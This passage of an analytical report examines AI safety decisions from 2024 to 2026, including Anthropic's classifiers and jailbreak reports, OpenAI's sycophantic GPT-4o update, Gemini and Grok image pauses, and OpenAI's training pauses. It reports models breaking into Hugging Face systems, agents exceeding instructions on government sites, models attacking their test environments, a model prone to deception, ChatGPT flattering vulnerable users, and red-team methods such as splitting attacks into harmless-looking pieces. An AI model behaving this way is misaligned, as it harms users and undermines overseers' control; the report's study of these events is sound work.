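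More than a hundred security experts sided with Anthropic and asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris acknowledged that the signatories had not read the report, so their letter shows how much they valued the model for defence but is little evidence about the technique. She had read it, but at Anthropic's request. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, who cited the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and asked whether security was the real motive, though his suspicion doesn't show what the officials were thinking.

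### A fix that brought the model back

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. It also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

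Restoring access was very probably part of the classifier's purpose, because the company built it with the government during the suspension and the controls ended once it was ready. The company did not, however, describe the classifier as a condition for getting the model back.

By Anthropic's account, the classifier did little for safety, because it blocked work that was routine for defenders and that weaker models could also do. It would be hard to justify under the break-even test if preventing harm were its only benefit, because it also blocked more harmless requests. The result is different if the classifier also ended the suspension. Suppose its extra false positives cost $100,000 a day, and keeping the model offline cost users and the company $20 million a day. Ending the suspension one day sooner would then save as much money as 200 days of false positives would cost.

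With numbers like these, a company would accept almost any filter that satisfied the government, even one it thought was pointless. That may be the right choice at the time, but the company should record its reason. Engineers should narrow a filter meant to address a danger when they learn that the danger is smaller or find a more precise way to stop it. But if the filter is there to satisfy officials, the company can't remove it based on better evidence about the danger unless the officials change their minds too.

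The classifier may still have improved safety somewhat. If the technique would have worked on harder flaws, blocking it closed a real gap. Anthropic also could not rule out that someone would find a more dangerous version.

Moussouris welcomed the model's return but wrote that the new classifier had slowed down defenders, as she had predicted. She argued that large organisations might get Mythos 5, but that most organisations needing help would never qualify and would be left with the weaker fallback. Meanwhile, attackers could use foreign and open models. She also thought that other American companies would make their safeguards too sensitive to avoid being the next target.

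The wide safety margin helped cause the episode. If Fable 5 had reviewed the code when the researchers first asked, they would not have needed a workaround and would have had no bypass to report. A wide margin makes serious jailbreaks harder, but it also creates many minor ones, because getting around a block on a harmless request counts as a jailbreak too. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with other companies, partly so that governments could distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

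### The restrictions come off

In August, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier that cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. This should have let people ask about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork again. Fable 5 still would not answer questions on virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, so professional biologists gained much less than the average suggests. Anthropic planned to serve them through separate programmes that check who they are.

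Fable 5.1, a stronger model, followed on September 1. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Kelly also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct blocks as well.

Part of the drop in interventions came from a policy change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, anyone may now ask the model to find flaws in source code, which is the form programmers write. The model still refuses to look for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run, because people who have only that version are more often attackers. If 30% of interventions had been on requests about source code, for example, allowing those requests would have cut the total by 30% without making the classifier any better at telling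 good requests from bad.

Anthropic measured the 60% cut in interventions against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which presumably included the classifier it added in July. If that classifier had raised interventions by half, the new safeguards would intervene only 40% less often than those at launch. Anthropic separately says in the system card that it expects significantly fewer false positives than at launch, though still more than with its less capable model Opus 5.

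Fable 5.1 will therefore do much of what the Amazon researchers needed a workaround to get. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic's policy allowed the model to find flaws in source code and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them. The policy still forbids working attacks.

Customers had been pressing for such changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A company that is losing business has a reason to loosen its safeguards whether or not doing so is safe.

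### Did the looser safeguards let more harm through?

Nobody has published evidence that they did. The evidence that they didn't comes mostly from tests and is better for hacking than for biology.

In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model without safeguards tries to get another model to carry out an attack, such as encrypting a victim's files, inside a sealed environment. The attacking model can send up to 400 requests and go back to an earlier point whenever a classifier blocks it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. On a separate set of undisguised harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score.

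Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into pieces that each looked harmless, and four of these sessions produced a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided, but the system card includes no test of this. A looser policy makes splitting easier because it allows more of the pieces. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

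These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1's safeguards are about as hard to break as before. But the model itself is more capable. With the safeguards off, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. If attackers get through equally often and gain more each time, the expected harm goes up.

There is less evidence on biology, where a mistake could do far more damage. Anthropic says it checked that the August classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rate. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards. The model's own refusals matter more when the classifier lets more questions through. In long test conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 when neither had extra instructions. The standing instructions on Anthropic's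 website helped close that gap.

Actual misuse would be more informative than tests. Anthropic (2026) reported on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says this case involved distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The other cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

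That is mildly reassuring about Fable 5 as it was in July. It is weak evidence about the looser safeguards, because the period includes less than four weeks of the new biology classifier and ends before Fable 5.1 came out. The report also covers only operations that Anthropic noticed. Someone who got dangerous information from a single ordinary-looking conversation might not appear in it, and might not use the information for years.

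Anthropic could learn more from its own records. It keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes, so reviewers could take a random sample of requests that the old classifier would have blocked and the new one allows. If they read 3,000 and found none harmful, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below one in 1,000. This would be good evidence that ordinary misuse had not surged. But a million newly allowed requests could still include as many as 1,000 harmful ones, and in biology a single one might cause a disaster.

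## What happened when a safer ChatGPT pleased users less?

Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to stop people who set out to do harm, but ChatGPT's flattery in the spring of 2025 affected people who only wanted an answer or some company. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they will like to hear, even if it is untrue or bad for them.

A classifier works poorly against sycophancy because there is no forbidden subject to block. The same warm reply can comfort one person after a bad day and encourage another who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI therefore had to change the model's usual way of responding, which affected every conversation. The main drawback was that some users liked the new style less.

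### An update that did well in its tests

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. To update it, OpenAI had the model write answers, scored them, and trained it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The score combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe, and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later wrote that the changes in the update had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

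The new version generally did well on tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users who got the new version seemed to like it.

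Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the user trial had gone well, then rolled it back within days. It has since said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller account in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions. Four employees said users preferred one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH had felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

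In its own accounts, OpenAI confirms that the testers had doubts and that the trial results were good. It also lists "usage patterns" among the things its trials measure, but only the employees say that this version brought people back more often.

### How a popular version can be the harmful one

Suppose a company tries a new version of a chatbot on 10,000 people. With the old version, half of them would have come back on any given day. The new one flatters them, and 52% come back. Ten of them are prone to delusions, and they now talk to the chatbot for hours every day instead of using it every other day. The company counts 5,200 daily users instead of 5,000, and five of the extra 200 are people the chatbot is harming.

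A larger trial, the usual way to detect a rare side effect, would not help here because the company would still count the harm as a success. With a million people, it would only measure the 52% more precisely.

Ratings have a similar weakness, because flattery pleases people before its bad effects appear. One user mockingly asked the April version whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Someone who asked seriously might have given that reply a thumbs-up and realized only after signing a lease that the advice was bad.

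The trial also had much the same bias as the training. OpenAI relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a good result could not show whether those ratings were a sound guide. The few expert testers were judging something else, so their opinion was worth more than their numbers suggested.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even if user trials looked good. It had previously used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to decide releases. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

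These changes address the mistake directly, because OpenAI can no longer release a version that fails on behaviour just because users like it. But someone still has to decide how serious a tester's vague doubt is, and in April OpenAI's managers knew about the doubts and still released the update.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of these updates, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company therefore accepted some sycophancy in a model used by hundreds of millions of people to keep those gains.

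In the following months, some users had long and damaging conversations with ChatGPT. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Nobody can tell how many of these crises an older version would have prevented. In principle, OpenAI could have kept GG for mathematics and code and sent emotional conversations to a less flattering model, which would have been less drastic than giving up the gains for everyone. It began testing a similar approach in September.

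### Safer answers and unhappy users

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 agreed with users less readily and pushed back against delusional ideas. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend.

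These complaints describe different losses. A novelist who gets worse suggestions has lost something useful, while a person who misses being called a genius may be better off. Both appear in usage figures as dissatisfied customers. Abruptly removing a chatbot can also distress people who depend on it, so a company may have good reason to make the change gradually even if the new model is safer.

The routing system that OpenAI began testing in September was a narrower fix. When a message touched on a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT might switch to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model that would handle it with more care, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). The switch was temporary, and the system decided separately for each message. Unlike Fable 5's fallback, which sends a risky request to a weaker model, this system sent the message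 to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to it.

Routing let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available for most conversations while reducing the danger in the riskiest ones. But people who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could be switched to another model just when they were upset. Turley wrote the statement in response to "strong reactions" from users, and said that ChatGPT would tell people which model was active if they asked. With a notice at the moment of the switch, users would not have had to suspect it and ask.

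OpenAI updated the default model again on October 3, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of the results.

| Subject | Share of weekly users showing possible signs | Fall in bad answers in recent use | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
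|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% of users is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

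A "bad answer" is one that did not fully meet OpenAI's standards. The falls in bad answers in recent use are relative to the mid-August version of GPT-5, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rate. If 100 in every 1,000 answers had been bad, a 65% fall would leave 35.

The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence in the announcement, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In OpenAI's automated test, the new model met the standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5. That is an 89% fall in bad answers, whereas the clinicians found only 39% fewer than from GPT-4o. The comparisons use different older models, so the figures need not match, but a gap this wide is a reason to treat the automated scores with caution.

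Outside researchers also found an improvement. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In August, after the parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

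OpenAI later addressed this weakness with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). OpenAI creates them only in rare, high-risk cases and keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses from the default model improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

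In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so a safety fix doesn't have to make a chatbot less popular. But the people the summaries are meant to protect may have felt differently about the more cautious answers.

### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025, the month of the safety update, Turley sent all employees a message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley reportedly wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

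The reporters do not say they saw the message or the memo. Since four people described the message, it very probably existed, but the public cannot check its exact wording or whether the memo's other goals included safety. Other parts of the story are better supported. Turley told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had begun tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that some colleagues had questioned why it mattered.

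The article includes a general response from OpenAI but no reply about the memo itself. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI was building ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it watched whether they returned because that showed the product was useful.

A 5% target gives a company little reason to pursue emotionally dependent users in particular. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. If all of them used ChatGPT every day and only half of other users did, they would make up about 0.3% of daily users, so losing all of them would hardly affect progress toward the target. The target instead creates pressure to adjust the chatbot's general manner, because a slightly warmer personality might bring back millions of people. The same change would also reach the few people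 it could harm.

OpenAI did make ChatGPT friendlier. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could soon choose from several personalities, including a friendly one. OpenAI had promised this choice in April, in its first account of the sycophancy episode, so the 5% target may not be the reason for the change. No published evidence shows that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet the target.

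### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after restoring it, though software developers could still use it through the API. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is low partly because it counts free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying subscribers, for example, then 2% of subscribers were still using it daily.

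For those six months, the people most attached to GPT-4o could keep using a model that clinicians had rated worse in a crisis. Routing reduced the danger, though OpenAI has not published how often it failed to switch a conversation that it should have. If OpenAI had set an end date when it restored the model, writers would still have had time to adapt, and the company would not have had to wait for demand to fade.

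### The states' lawsuits

State officials had by then begun to treat sycophancy as a consumer protection problem. In December 2025, a group of state Attorneys General wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and later that month a group of states subpoenaed it for documents. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the states wanted to know, among other things, how OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", according to Fortune (2026).

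The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that users would have longer conversations, which would bring in more subscriptions and training data. A private suit, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes a similar allegation about GPT-4o after a user's suicide. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who studied the chat logs of a man ChatGPT had convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT flattered the man in 91% of its messages to him.

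This evidence shows that ChatGPT was very agreeable, but not that OpenAI made it so on purpose. Except for OpenAI's public statements, Florida makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand. Internal documents could settle the question if the lawsuits or the subpoena uncover them.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that it called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight separate investigations. Texas has also sued, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).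 California sued in November over what it calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants states to set policies for the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026, the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that everything the eight states allege may have happened before that release. If so, the suits provide little evidence about whether the newest safeguards work. Common Sense Media examined those safeguards and said in October that some did not work as intended.

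OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average can hide the people most at risk. If 98 teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and two used it for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media also questioned whether OpenAI knows which users are teenagers.

OpenAI has argued in a private suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to apply to sycophancy, because OpenAI's testers noticed the model's manner before the April release.

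### Did the pursuit of users cause the harm?

OpenAI accepts that user ratings probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic and that a good user trial persuaded it to release the update. Both are strong evidence that user approval is a bad test of safety, but they do not show that a target for daily users caused the problem. The 5% goal came about six months after the April update, so it cannot have influenced that release. Daily and weekly return rates were already important to the company by the time of that release, but a laboratory with no usage target could train a model on ratings and get the same result. A researcher had warned of sycophantic models in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

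OpenAI's later behaviour supports neither the harshest nor the kindest account of its motives. It withdrew HH within days, even though it had done well in the trial, which is hard to reconcile with Florida's claim that the company wanted to keep users hooked "by any means". But users were mocking HH in public, so keeping it might have hurt the company more than withdrawing it. When the complaints died down, OpenAI kept GG, which was still sycophantic but less so than HH.

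It is harder still to determine how much harm sycophancy did. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, many of whom would have had a crisis in any given month without it, so a count of tragic cases doesn't show how many it caused or worsened. No one has published figures showing whether fewer users came to harm after the October update.

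OpenAI could learn more from its releases by choosing at random who gets a safer model first, then comparing signs of distress in the two groups over the following weeks. It could also examine where a rise in use comes from, because flattering answers can help meet a usage target, though not an uptime target. If a new version brings back people who had stopped using ChatGPT for work, the rise is probably good news. If most of it comes from people who were already talking to the chatbot for hours a day, the company should hold the release until it knows why.

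## When should a developer switch off a feature or pause a model?

Withdrawing a feature or a model is quick but takes it away from everyone, so companies often try something milder first. Google, xAI and OpenAI each faced this choice between 2024 and 2026.

| Decision | Speed | Breadth | Main cost | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google stops Gemini drawing people | Within days of complaints spreading | Pictures of people only | Six months without the feature | A much improved version |
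| xAI restricts Grok's image tools | 7 days to a first limit, 12 to a wider one | First free users, then some edits of real people | Free users lost a popular tool | None announced |
| OpenAI pauses training after July 2026 | At once for the riskiest research | Some research and training, but no products | Delays to research and new models | Each job had to meet new security rules |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Before the public had the model | One new version | Customers waited for an upgrade | No published test |

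### Google and the pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from 1943 and complaining that it sometimes refused to draw white people. On February 22 Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, but still let it draw landscapes, animals and objects.

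The fault came partly from an earlier fix for bias. Image models trained on pictures from the internet tend to draw some groups far more often than others. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Removing the tuning would probably have brought back the old bias, so Google had no quick fix it could trust.

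When Google stopped generating pictures of people, users lost little because the feature was new and other companies offered similar tools. Google also had a strong reason to act quickly, since the pictures embarrassed it more than anyone else.

A few days later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said he hoped to have the feature back in a couple of weeks. It returned on August 28, about six months after the suspension. A company that had planned for a two-week outage would have underestimated its length by a factor of about 13. By then Google had a new image model, Imagen 3, and new limits. Gemini would not make realistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children or of very violent or sexual scenes. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English.

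### Grok and the pictures of real women

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and runs it on the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let people edit other users' pictures with Grok. Many used it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes without their consent. Grok often posted the result publicly as a reply to the woman's own post.

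xAI knew about the problem by January 2, 2026, at the latest. By then an employee had written on X that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. Grok's account also posted that xAI had found lapses and was urgently fixing them, although a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what a company knows. The general danger was older news, since the technology site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request.

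On January 9 xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, because it turned a tool for making unlawful images into a "premium service". Requiring payment might deter some people, because it gives the company their name and card number, but it doesn't change which images the tool will produce. Free users could still make such pictures in Grok's separate app and on its website.

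Five days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for both subscribers and free users. It also said it would block such pictures in places where they were illegal. Fewer such images then appeared publicly, but the private chatbot continued to produce them. In mid-January, after X announced the new limits, Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests, and later in the month for 29 of 43, in some cases after the reporters had said the person did not consent.

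The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, out of 4.4 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had once sued, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its total should be higher because it counted images of men and children as well as women. Neither organisation could check whether every person shown was real or had agreed.

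If xAI had switched off image editing on January 2 instead of limiting it on January 9, it would have prevented roughly 1.4 million of these images at the newspaper's average rate, or 1.9 million at the campaign group's. Suppose every image Grok posted, harmful or not, was worth 50 cents to the person who asked for it. Each day of a complete stop would then have cost users about $245,000 and prevented 200,000 sexualised images. The stop would have been worth it if the average sexualised image did more than about $1.20 of harm. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, the break-even harm would be about $12 for each of those images, which is very little for a fake sexual image that strangers can copy and keep.

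xAI put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, that Grok was supposed to refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed the fault at once when somebody tricked it. He also accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. Punishing users is useful against a few determined offenders, but it comes after the image has spread, and here the requests came by the thousand in public. Musk's point about naked minors also leaves out most of the complaints, which concerned adults and children in revealing clothes.

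Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely on January 10 and 11. Users there lost its help with homework and translation as well as the image tools. If xAI had turned off the editing feature a week earlier, those governments would have had less reason to block the rest of Grok.

### OpenAI stops work on its own models

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. According to OpenAI, it soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

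The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Customers kept the models they already had, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that work on products continued.

OpenAI imposed a further restriction because of a test result. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, although Astra had played no part in the July break-in. The company had already set this threshold in its Preparedness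 Framework, a policy first published in 2023, so this time it could act before anyone got hurt, without inventing a standard under pressure.

OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, which was sensible because it needed that research to find out whether the other work could safely resume. A significant number of other jobs were still waiting on August 18. OpenAI's largest planned training run also stayed on hold while the company studied smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

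OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 after setting higher safety and security standards for it, but said it was still holding back some smaller experiments. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The large run was for later versions of Astra, so keeping it on hold need not have delayed this launch. Before the release, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. With its production safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

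For future pauses, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious monitoring alerts puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Suppose a training run produces 20 such alerts a month. Staff clear 15 in time, and the other five each stop the run for six hours before staff find they are false. The run would lose 30 hours, or about 4% of the month. That is a modest loss if even one alert in several years is real and serious.

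The rule still allows a model to keep acting while people investigate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account, staff decide whether to pause. Nolan describes Anthropic's comparable system as ending a suspicious task first and then alerting a person. Stopping before anyone checks the alarm is safer but interrupts more harmless work. The interruption hardly matters for a test that engineers can rerun the next morning.

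### A second pause and a cancelled launch

OpenAI announced another pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead linked the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access in September. The reports could both be right, since OpenAI may have had more than one reason to pause.

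The September incident suggests that the earlier conditions for resuming were too weak or that OpenAI had not applied them everywhere. In August, OpenAI had already introduced a requirement to isolate risky work from the internet. This time, before resuming work, it barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on October 1. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

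On September 28, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model scored poorly on tests of alignment, or how well a model acts as its makers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its task. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Jackson wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release.

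A company loses the least by stopping a model before release. No customer has built a product on it, no attacker has learned to misuse it, and the previous version still works. If the company had to deal with the same defects after release, it would have to either leave them in place or take something away from users.

### Did OpenAI stop enough, and for the right reasons?

Several critics thought the measures too narrow. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher whose study of flattery Florida cited, told Nolan the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

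A narrow pause can be the right one. The danger in July came from capable models running with tools inside OpenAI's research systems, and stopping a customer from drafting a letter with an older model would not have reduced it. The more serious problem is that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had paused the right uses. Forlini noted in August that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in, which made it hard to say whether the new protections were adequate. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research described vulnerabilities they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

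Others doubted the motives for the slowdown. TechSpot complained that OpenAI had not said when it began or when normal development would return, and questioned how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the decision. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies in September, while OpenAI was short of computing power. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing if it can use the idle machines to serve customers.

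Some evidence suggests that safety was one of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, though it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation of the break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping staff is also a commercial motive, but it favored a pause, as safety did. OpenAI probably had several motives, which matter mainly for predicting what it will do when a pause is expensive and nobody outside is watching.

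The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic, its main rival. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July. That pause may well have been in progress when Anthropic said it didn't need one. The statement could still have been accurate if "a pause" meant stopping everything, but readers in August would have got the wrong idea.

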